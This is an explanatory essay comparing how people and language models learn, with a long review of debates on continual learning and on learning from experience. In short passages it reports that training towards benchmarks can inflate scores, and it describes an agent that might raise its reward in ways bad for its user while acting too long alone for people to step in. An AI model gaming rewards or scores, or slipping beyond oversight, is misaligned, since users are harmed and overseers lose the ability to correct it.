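# What people learn from the world, school and work that language models do not

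## How people and language models each become competent

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These models write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems, but they acquire these abilities differently from people. A person spends years interacting with the physical world before starting school, spends more years in school before starting work, and then keeps learning at work. A language model gets most of its ability from recorded material and normally stops learning before people start using it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think a model must learn on the job before it can do what a skilled worker does. Others think learning has to come from acting in the world, and still others expect text, longer inputs and more training to be enough.

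### From infancy to skilled work

A nurse spends her first year of life learning mostly by watching and listening. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) collects some of the findings on this period. At six months, infants can tell apart both monkey faces and human faces. By nine months, they have specialised in human faces and lost their sensitivity to differences between monkey faces. Between six and twelve months, they get better at hearing the sounds of their native language and worse at hearing foreign ones.

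*How Do You Learn to Walk?* recorded infants of 12 to 19 months in free play and found that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, in short bouts along paths that kept changing direction. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* describes infants handling objects in much the same way, exploring dozens an hour in short bursts. Nobody sets them exercises, and Ossmy (2024) contrasts this with school mathematics, where a pupil works from clear examples. Infants learn to walk, talk and deal with other people through huge amounts of varied practice spread over time, because these skills have to work in situations that never quite repeat.

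Children then start school, at age 6 in nearly three out of four of the countries that the OECD's *How much time do students spend in the classroom?* covers. There, a teacher chooses exercises, marks the answers and explains mistakes. OECD members, most of them rich countries, require an average of 7,642 hours of instruction over nine years of primary and lower secondary school, ranging from 5,304 hours in Poland to 11,000 in Australia. These are the hours set by regulation, and actual teaching time can differ. Reading, writing, literature and mathematics take up 41% of the compulsory time in primary school.

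To qualify in the United Kingdom, the nurse then needs a degree that meets the Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Standards for pre-registration nursing programmes* (2018), which the council updated in January 2023. The degree takes at least three academic years and 4,600 hours. At least 2,300 of those hours must be practice, and no more than 600 of the required practice hours can be simulated, so every student spends at least 1,700 hours in real care settings. Students on placement are "supernumerary", meaning the hospital may not count them among the staff it needs for safe care. They give care under supervision, which decreases as they become proficient. They must also score 100% on a test of medicine calculations.

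Electricians spend less of their training in a classroom. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, most entrants in the United States finish high school and then serve a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training a year and some technical instruction. The on-the-job training totals 8,000 to 10,000 hours, more than the average OECD pupil spends in nine years of compulsory lessons. Apprentices who finish become journey workers, who may work on their own subject to licensing rules, and some later become master electricians. Many electricians must take further courses to keep their licences, partly because the electrical code changes.

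A newly qualified nurse is not yet an expert. Patricia Benner, an American nursing theorist, described five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Novices have no experience of applying rules, so they apply them without regard to context. According to Daily Nurse, nurses become competent after two or three years in the same or similar situations, while OCOLearnOK's *Novice to Expert Nursing Theorist* gives one to two years, citing a 2009 book by Benner and colleagues. A nurse who starts her degree at 18 therefore becomes competent between 22 and 24. There is no set time for becoming an expert, and WSNA's *Novice to expert* advises readers to think of the stages as skills mastered rather than years worked.

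The evidence behind the stages is descriptive. *From beginner to expert* (1992) drew on group interviews in which 105 intensive-care nurses from eight hospitals told stories from their practice. The researchers also watched and interviewed some of the nurses at length, and they distinguished four levels of practice. Interviews of this kind can show how experienced nurses differ from new ones, but not how much of the difference comes from years on the ward.

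In *From Novice to Expert*, Nursology's summary of Benner's work, a nurse at the last stage grasps what a situation requires "beyond rules, guidelines, and maxims". Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, had already called this kind of competence *tacit knowledge*, meaning know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how, and an experienced nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may not be able to explain it at all. Tacit knowledge differs from knowledge that simply never got written down, such as which cupboard holds the spare batteries, which a colleague can explain in one sentence.

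### Turing's child machine

The idea of putting a machine through a similar history is as old as the field of artificial intelligence. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) traced the adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He thought that writing a program to imitate an adult mind would be slow, so he proposed writing one that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

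Turing built a simple machine that learned from rewards and punishments, but he did not consider the experiment a real success. He pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number given. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and would be punished many times before getting it right. The machine therefore also needed language, so that a teacher could tell it things directly.

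Turing did not settle whether a learning machine should have a body. He thought a machine without legs or eyes could still learn, and he cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, to show that education needs only some form of two-way communication. But at the end of the paper he also described giving a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He recommended trying both this approach and one that starts with abstract activities such as chess.

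### How developers train a language model

A language model begins closer to Turing's blank notebook than any child does. It is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a *weight*, that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them, and they store whatever the model learns.

The first and largest phase is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text and sometimes other recorded data. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then changes the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

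$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, 𝒟 for the collection of texts, and the term inside the sum for the log of the probability that the model gave to token number *t* on the basis of all the tokens before it.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of an openly released model. The developers pretrained it on 7.1 trillion tokens, then "mid-trained" it on about 100 billion tokens (1.4% as many), weighted towards science and reasoning. Next, they lengthened its *context window*, the text that a model can take into account at once, from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the same three phases, in the same order, for another open model.

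At this point the model can continue any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this "knowledge without behavior". Developers teach the model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on smaller and more selective data. They collect pairs of instructions and good responses and train the model to predict the response from the instruction. Many add preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that get higher scores from human judges or from a small model trained to imitate them.

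The last phase of training for many current models is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check automatically, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a test. The program scores several attempts at each task, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose this method because all their tasks had an unambiguous check. They therefore didn't need a separate model to estimate the quality of answers, and avoided the risk that its errors might overwhelm the training signal.

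Reinforcement learning is the phase of training closest to human practice, and Turing's limit applies to it. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas pretraining gives the model something to correct at every token. *What Broke & Why* adds that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". Pretraining therefore has to come first, so that some of the model's attempts are worth rewarding. Children learn in nearly the reverse order, falling thousands of times before they read their first book.

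Developers can also combine what several models have learned into one model, which no school can do with pupils. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models in mathematics, coding and other fields from the same base model, then training a single model to match the experts' output probabilities on text it had generated itself.

### What happens to a correction

After the developer trains and releases a model, it is normally a *frozen model*, meaning that its weights do not change while it is in use. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that AI companies have in effect outsourced learning to the engineers who gather the data and run each training phase.

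Suppose our nurse uses such a model to draft handover notes, and the draft lists medicines before allergies. She tells it that her ward puts allergies first. Her correction enters the context window as more text. The model's weights don't change, but it computes its next answer from everything in the window, so the next draft and those after it have the right order. This improvement within a session from material in the context window is called *in-context learning*, and it can look just like a colleague learning from a correction.

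When she closes the session, the contents of the window are lost unless something has saved them. The next morning she opens a new session with the same weights, and the model is as likely to put medicines first as it was before she corrected it. Praise doesn't change the weights either, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out.

Many products reduce this problem with *external memory*, meaning notes, rules or records that the software keeps outside the model and reads back in later sessions. If the product saved a line about allergies, that line goes into the new context window and the model writes the draft correctly. Transformer compares this to the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot form new memories. The correction could also reach the weights of a later model if the developer keeps the conversation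 and includes it in the training data, but that would have to wait for another training run, and one ward's habit would be a tiny part of the data.

Unlike the frozen model, the nurse's human colleague engages in *continual learning*, gaining new knowledge and skill over time while keeping the old. *On-the-job learning* is continual learning from the tasks, feedback and mistakes that come up in actual use. Developers cannot achieve this just by leaving the training algorithm on, because training a network on new material can wipe out earlier abilities (*catastrophic forgetting*), and after long training some networks become worse at learning anything new (*loss of plasticity*). Another reason to freeze the model, Transformer notes, is that malicious users could teach it to be racist if every user's feedback changed the weights.

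### Four separate differences

People who complain that language models "don't learn like people" usually mix up four things. The four are easier to tell apart if we ask what would remain after fixing any one of them.

The handover example illustrates the lack of lasting learning after deployment. An engineer could fix this completely by updating the model's weights every night from the day's conversations, but the model would still never have touched a patient. Conversely, a robot that runs on frozen weights has cameras and hands, but its weights don't change even after a thousand days of work.

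Lack of direct contact with the physical world is therefore a separate concern, and Dupoux and colleagues list it as such. It raises the problem of *grounding*, the connection between words and the things, sensations and actions they refer to. Some models now learn from images and video as well as text, so the common description of models as learning from "text only" is no longer accurate. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) builds on Qwen3.5, a model whose pretraining included images on a large scale. The experimental model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) learned from 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion of image data with accompanying text. The training data in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also included video paired with a record of the actions taken in it. But all of this material was recorded by others, so the models could not choose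 where to point the camera or pick up a cup to see what was underneath.

*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and models do badly on it. The nurse will not read anything close to 7.1 trillion tokens in her life. The other two fixes would not close this gap, since a robot that learned every night might still need ten thousand attempts where an apprentice needs five. Sample efficiency also determines how useful on-the-job learning could be, because a workplace may offer only one example of a given mistake.

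Language models get little tacit knowledge from text because experts cannot write it down. Models can still learn skills that no manual describes through reinforcement learning, provided that a program can check the result. When a model writes code, for example, tests can show within seconds whether it fails. A nurse learns to sense when a patient is about to get worse by seeing, over years, what happens to her patients, and no program at the bedside checks that judgment automatically.

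## The view that models must learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) is the best-known case that models must learn on the job. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote it to explain why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than many of his guests did. He has since defined AGI as AI that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

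By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his show with language models. He asked them to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips for social media and write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks are short and both start and end with text, so models should do them well. He rated the results five out of ten, and they did not improve with practice. He kept paying a person to do the transcripts. His human editors, meanwhile, had become extremely good by noticing what his audience liked.

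Patel added to the argument in December 2025, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, and in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Employees are valuable mainly because they learn in the job. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.
2. A model does not do this. It keeps the abilities it came with, however long a firm uses it.
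3. Users cannot make up for this with written instructions, because much of what an employee learns does not fit into them.
4. Developers cannot make up for it by training the model in advance, because most jobs depend on too many skills that are peculiar to one firm or one week.
5. Models therefore cannot replace most office workers until they can learn on the job.

Hardly anyone disputes that a frozen model keeps the abilities it came with. The other premises are more open to question, and Patel supports them mostly with examples from his own work. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the first essay at length and collected other people's replies. In one, Matt Reardon accused Patel of assuming that the work he knows best is harder than average to automate. In another, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning and a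 bit of reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks, but that companies hadn't turned this into an easy product.

### The saxophone lesson

Patel uses a music lesson to explain why he distrusts written instructions. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at her first mistake and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having practised. She fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for the pupil after her. Patel thinks no child would learn to play like this, however good the notes became.

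Each new pupil stands for a new session with the same frozen model. The notes stand for the prompt or whatever the product has saved in external memory. The notes improve from one pupil to the next, but each pupil makes only one attempt.

Patel saw something similar when he wrote essays with a model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model his version. The suggestions then improved, but the model lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended. Summaries did not solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarises long sessions to free up room in the context window. It would often undo an improvement that Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

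Zvi replied that the teacher in this story can do things no real teacher can. She can hand over notes running to hundreds of thousands of words, and she can test which notes work by sending in exactly the same pupil, in the same state of mind, as often as she likes. To restore the lost writing style, Zvi suggested starting each session with a selection of earlier rewrites. He also suggested that a programmer could protect an improvement by explaining it in a code comment, though he admitted that he had not checked whether this works.

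The suggestion about rewrites is good. In Patel's account, the model picked up his style from a paragraph he had rewritten, without him having to describe it. He could save that paragraph and use it again. The saxophone is a harder case because playing it well leaves no text behind. A lot of work falls between the two. Our nurse could save her corrected handover notes, but not whatever prompted her to check a patient again.

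### Skills built in beforehand

If users can't teach a model on the job, developers can try to teach it everything beforehand. In the December essay, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People, by contrast, don't need to rehearse every program they might one day use. He thinks this kind of training is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI is close. He argues that there is no point in drilling models on Excel now if they will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

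His main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist thought it would be a long time before AI could do her job. She had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy.

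Patel accepts that someone could train that model, but he argues that it would not be worth the trouble. The laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so someone would have to collect and label examples from that laboratory, train the model and test it. They would have to repeat this work for the biologist's next small task. A new human colleague could learn each task from a short explanation and some practice. According to Patel, people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgment and on context they picked up at work, and these things change from day to day.

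One objection is that a developer only has to train a skill once to give it to every copy of the model. Patel agrees that this makes sense for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

Others have told him that the practice environments are only a step towards an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn like people. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied researchers for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so laboratories that teach this must expect their models to stay bad at learning on the job. This inference is weak, since a company might teach its model to make slides just because customers will pay for them this year.

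Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, gave a better answer in a comment on the essay. He wrote that automated researchers would not need to learn as people do, only to speed up ordinary research enough to fit five to fifteen years of progress into one to three. He also suggested considering all the copies of a model together. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of copies collecting data and building practice environments could still learn it sooner. He made an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars to learn how.

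### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel's June 2026 essay is largely about such exceptions. He starts by asking why models have improved more slowly at using a computer than at writing code, even though a program can check both kinds of work. For example, it can check whether the right item arrived from an online shop.

His answer is that a task must also be *grindable*, meaning that a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. To train a model to code, a developer takes a piece of software with a missing feature, makes a thousand identical copies and lets the model try to add the feature in each. The training algorithm can then compare the attempts. A developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and programs for models to practise on, but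 so far this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects models to build these imitations themselves once they are good enough at coding, so he thinks computer use may soon be solved.

Patel sees no such way out for running a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. The result may take months or years, and nobody can then go back, change one decision and see what would have happened. A model trained by reinforcement learning needs those comparisons because a single win or loss provides very little information about which of its many actions mattered. Patel asks what practice environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, who won a Senate seat in Texas in 1948. People learn from a handful of campaigns, but he roughly estimates that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient.

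The slow progress on computer use does not prove this, because it has other possible causes. Patel mentions that models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of the context window. He also grants that training on repeatable tasks might carry over to other tasks, as the laboratories are betting. His evidence against that bet is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may get worse when they handle longer inputs in use than they did in training. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because a model could struggle with inputs of unfamiliar length and still apply what it learned from coding to running a business.

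Patel thinks that what a model learns on the job has to be stored in its weights, whereas some researchers hope that a model could learn a job within one session, by fitting six months of work into the context window. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, and that almost none of this improves the models. Yet a developer could find out from this use what organisations need and what mistakes the model tends to make there. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship and is given more and more classroom case studies instead.

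### How researchers acquire judgment

Scientific research is only partly repeatable in this sense. A junior researcher can often find out within hours or days that she designed an experiment badly, but she may need months to find out that the question was not worth asking. She therefore gets few chances to learn how to choose questions, and has to learn as much as possible from each.

Experienced researchers recommend several ways for a junior researcher to develop her judgment. She can write down what she expects before the results come in, and later check where she was wrong. She can also guess what her supervisor will say before asking and, when the answer surprises her, find out what the supervisor knew or noticed that she did not. After some years she will have tacit knowledge of which ideas are promising.

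An engineer can prompt a model to do all of this, including keeping a log of its predictions. It is much harder to get the model to pick out the important lesson and apply it to the next project without a reminder. Together, copies of a model gather research experience far faster than any one person, so they would have plenty to learn from.

### Sutskever and Karpathy

In late 2025 two AI researchers made related arguments on Patel's podcast. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said the term AGI had misled people because it suggests a finished mind that can already do every job (Patel 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*). By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He would rather build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little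 but is eager to learn, and send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. Releasing the system would then include a period of trial and error on the job.

Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and the model introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model brings back the first. To explain the gap, he imagined two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. Developers choose training tasks partly with the tests in mind, so a high score may be a poor guide to how well a model does other work.

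Sutskever thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. Fixing the forgetting that Patel complains about would not be enough, because a model that remembered every lesson but could apply it only to nearly identical cases would still do its job badly.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, suggested judging an AI agent the way one would judge an employee or an intern. In *Andrej Karpathy* (Patel, 2025), he said that agents could not yet do such a person's work, partly because "they don't have continual learning". He compared the context window to what a person takes in during a day. He thinks that the brain works through the day's events during sleep and stores some of them more permanently, and that language models have no equivalent step. He expected all the problems he listed to take about a decade to solve, which Fortune (2025) reported in October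 as "at least a decade". Karpathy said the figure came from intuition, after some 15 years of watching predictions about AI succeed or fail.

Besides the lack of continual learning, Karpathy said that agents were not intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly and could not use a computer properly. One of his examples suggests that carrying lessons over from one session to the next would not have been enough by itself. While he was writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot from scratch, he replaced a standard component with his own code. Coding models kept trying to put the standard component back, even as they worked on the code that replaced it. Karpathy thought they remembered too well how programmers usually do things.

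Neither Sutskever nor Karpathy offered experimental results on this point. Both referred in the interviews to Patel's earlier arguments for continual learning, so they did not reach their views entirely independently of him.

### Whether the economy needs models that learn

In the June 2025 essay, Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had said on the podcast that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar work within five years.

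Zvi thinks Patel is wrong that models need continual learning to transform the economy. He argues that even models that never improved beyond the level of mid-2025 would transform it, because businesses would reorganise their work around what models do well rather than give up as soon as a model didn't fit a job designed for a person.

He also thinks people forget how much it costs to train a human. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and in many jobs a new employee loses the employer money for years. Hardly any company has invested that much in fitting a model to one job, partly because a better model is always about to come out. If progress stalled, the investment would start to pay off, and a company could copy the trained model as often as it liked.

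Greenblatt added that other limitations made most useful tasks too hard for models. In June 2025 they could not match a software engineer given three hours, which is too little time to learn much on the job. A year later, Patel himself wrote that models were solving more and more ambitious problems over longer and longer periods. They had become more useful without learning from their users in the way he thinks necessary.

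In December 2025, Patel argued that explaining slow AI adoption by the time companies need to adopt any new technology is "cope" that hides missing capabilities. He borrowed an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy immediately. Patel argued that an AI with the abilities of a human worker should find one even faster. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and an employer who wanted another copy would know exactly what he was getting, which is never true of a new hire. Companies hire people all the time, so Patel concluded that they would already be using such an AI everywhere if it existed.

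This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that today's models are equal to human workers and that only slow managers hold them back. Zvi instead expects firms to use models as tools and change their work to suit them, which can take years even when the tool is excellent. A software engineer commenting on Zvi's post noted that many ordinary businesses can't use a spreadsheet well enough to predict when a warehouse will run out of parts. That is only an anecdote, but people have been able to make such predictions with spreadsheets for decades.

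Patel and Zvi also disagree less about what to expect than their wording suggests. Patel's estimate allows for the loss of nearly a quarter of all white-collar jobs, which many people would call a transformation.

### How the forecasts stand

Patel attached dates to his views. "Even odds" in the table means that he would take a 50/50 bet on the year.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in October 2026 |
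|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory releases something it calls continual learning | December 2025 | 2026 | Less than three months left |
| Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish | June 2025 | 2028 | Open |
| Models start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year | December 2025 | 2030 | Probably early |
| Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | June 2025 | 2032 | Open |

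The tax forecast covers a week's work for a competent manager, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the return. Two Anthropic researchers had told Patel they expected such agents by the end of 2026. He bet against them, and his remarks in June 2026 about slow progress on computer use suggest he was right.

Zvi would bet on earlier dates than Patel for both the taxes and learning on the job. He quotes Kokotajlo's reply to the June 2025 essay. Kokotajlo gave even odds on flexible learning by the end of 2028, because he expects automated coding to speed up AI research before then. Greenblatt's dates were close to Patel's.

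Patel expects learning on the job to arrive gradually. In December 2025 he thought it might take another five to ten years to get from the first products to human level. In June 2026 he sketched what an early version might look like at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week, the person gives it a thumbs up, and the developer trains the underlying model on what the AI learned. By then, he imagines, models would improve mainly through use.

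The evidence on Patel's revenue forecast has changed fastest. Anthropic's annualised revenue has passed $65 billion, according to one source cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). OpenAI's has passed $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026). Together that is over $105 billion a year. Patel had expected revenue on this scale to come with significant progress on continual learning. Most of it has come from models whose weights stay fixed in use, which supports Zvi's view that frozen models can be worth a great deal. The total is still at most about 1% of the tens of trillions of dollars that Patel says knowledge workers earn each year.

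## The view that learning must come from acting in the world

Patel would be satisfied with a model that learned first from text and then on the job. Other researchers think recorded text should not be the main thing a machine learns from. Some of them argue that a learner has to try things and see what happens, because imitation cannot take it beyond what people already know. Others argue that words mean nothing to a system that has never perceived what they refer to.

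These reasons often appear together, but a system can satisfy one without the other. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself learns from the consequences of its moves without perceiving any physical objects. A photo-labeling model whose training has ended connects words with how things look, but it doesn't learn from what people do with its labels.

### Learning from consequences

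The best-known argument for learning from experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field of reinforcement learning. They accept that a model can become competent at many human skills by imitating people, but they doubt that it can become much better than people this way, because new theorems and technologies are not in the existing data. They also think developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. The essay describes progress from human data as "demonstrably slowing" but gives no measurement of the slowdown.

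In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. In the formula that Dupoux and colleagues give, with the sum written out, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

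where $r_t$ is the reward for the action taken at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 now. With γ at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing.

In pretraining, a language model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions partly determine the states it encounters, so it sees the results of its own decisions, including the bad ones. Sutton's slides for the Deep RL Course define knowledge as the ability to predict experience. A language model also makes predictions, but in pretraining they are about text that someone else wrote.

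Suppose that doctors at a hospital give a drug to 90 of 100 severely ill patients and to 10 of 100 mildly ill ones. The drug lowers the risk of dying from 50% to 40% in the severe cases and from 20% to 10% in the mild ones. On average, 37 of the 100 patients who take it will die, against 23 of the 100 who do not. A system trained on these records will correctly predict more deaths among patients who take the drug, but it would be wrong to advise against the drug on that basis. Someone who gave the drug to patients at random would soon see that it helps.

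Dupoux and colleagues argue that systems that only observe struggle to tell correlation from causation. Observation can sometimes be enough, for instance if the records of a drug's use state how ill each patient was. Text also reports the results of many experiments, so a language model can read in a published trial that the drug works. But it cannot read the result of an experiment nobody has done, and nobody has recorded most of what its own actions would cause.

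Sutton gives an everyday example in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an August 2026 podcast episode from Sequoia Capital. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to work out how to say "Paris", because nobody can tell her how to move the muscles of her mouth. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, adds that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound.

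Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, objected that pupils at school learn from the right answers. Sutton replied that school is a tiny part of what people learn, and that people did without it until a few hundred years ago. When Huang added that squirrels can't prove theorems, he answered that such advanced things are fairly easy for computers, whereas moving and seeing are hard. His point about school is fair for intelligence in general, but less convincing for nurses and electricians, who cannot qualify without years of instruction.

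### Rewards that come from the world

Developers often train models on the judgment of people who rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits a model to what its raters can appreciate. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens when someone acts on the answer. For example, a cake recipe could be rated by people who have eaten the cake instead of by an expert guessing from the recipe.

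"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, uses AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, as its main example. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks every step, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

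Silver and Sutton want to extend this to agents that act and observe continuously for months or years. They describe a health assistant that reads its user's sleep and activity from wearable devices and adapts its advice over time. If the user asks to get fitter, a neural network turns the request into a reward that combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The combination then changes according to how satisfied the user is, so that the assistant does not increase the reward in ways that are bad for the user. Silver and Sutton concede that this does not guarantee the right goals, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

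According to a footnote in the essay, an agent can adapt either by changing its weights or within its context window. A model with fixed weights that kept good notes might therefore count as learning from experience. Sutton was stricter on the podcast. When Huang pointed out that today's assistants build up memories of their users, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that he objected only to stopping the learning afterwards, a point on which Patel agrees.

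### A world larger than any agent

Sutton and Javed explain why learning should never stop with what they call the *big world hypothesis*. Javed was already presenting it in March 2023, according to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the talks page of a Canadian AI institute. The later version in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". The argument runs as follows:

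1. The world contains many other agents, some as complex as the learner, so no agent can hold a full model of it.
2. An agent must therefore work with approximations, and rough ones.
3. A rough approximation can fit the part of the world the agent is in, but not every part at once.
4. Whenever the agent moves to another part, or its own part changes, it has to learn again.

Faster computers would not help, because they also make the world more complex. For example, neither of the world's two largest AI systems could fully model the other.

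The world is almost certainly bigger than any agent, but that alone does not mean an agent must keep learning. A pocket calculator can do far more sums than it could store, and it never needs an update, because a few rules cover them all. The hypothesis therefore matters for a job to the extent that the job depends on particulars that no general rule covers. A nurse can learn the rules for most medicine doses once, but she has to keep learning the habits of her ward and the condition of each patient. She could write some of this down.

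*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with a rival, the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues. According to this rival, as developers ask larger models to solve more tasks, fewer internal models of the world will be good enough for every task. If large models converge on the way reality works, an agent trained on enough tasks could handle the real world without further practice. Nobody has shown which hypothesis describes ordinary work better.

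Theoretical work on the big world doesn't settle this either. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in an environment for testing continual learning, extra capacity should always help the agent, and the best agent of limited capacity should never stop learning. These are requirements for a good test, so they cannot show that a hospital or an office meets them. *The World Is Bigger!* treats the agent as part of its environment, which constrains the agent however large it is, so no limit has to be set by hand.

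### Simulators and synthetic data

Sutton calls the use of synthetic training data, which a program can generate when experience is scarce, "a big mistake". He says such a program simulates a small world and omits things that matter, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what an investor is thinking. Javed adds that people have to decide which data are worth generating. To train a drone to fly by echolocation, like a bat, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

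Huang replied that several new self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers must have kept checking the simulator against the road and fixing it when it was wrong. He would let the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

This shows that simulation takes a lot of engineering, not that it fails, and a company will pay for that engineering if the product is valuable enough. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix…* also notes that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Developers already use a lot of synthetic data in those fields.

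### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build such an agent, as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The name matches the Oak architecture, Sutton's design for an agent that learns its own model of the world and plans with it. According to the abstract of his talk, *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns continually, and the agent also learns a separate rate of change for each weight.

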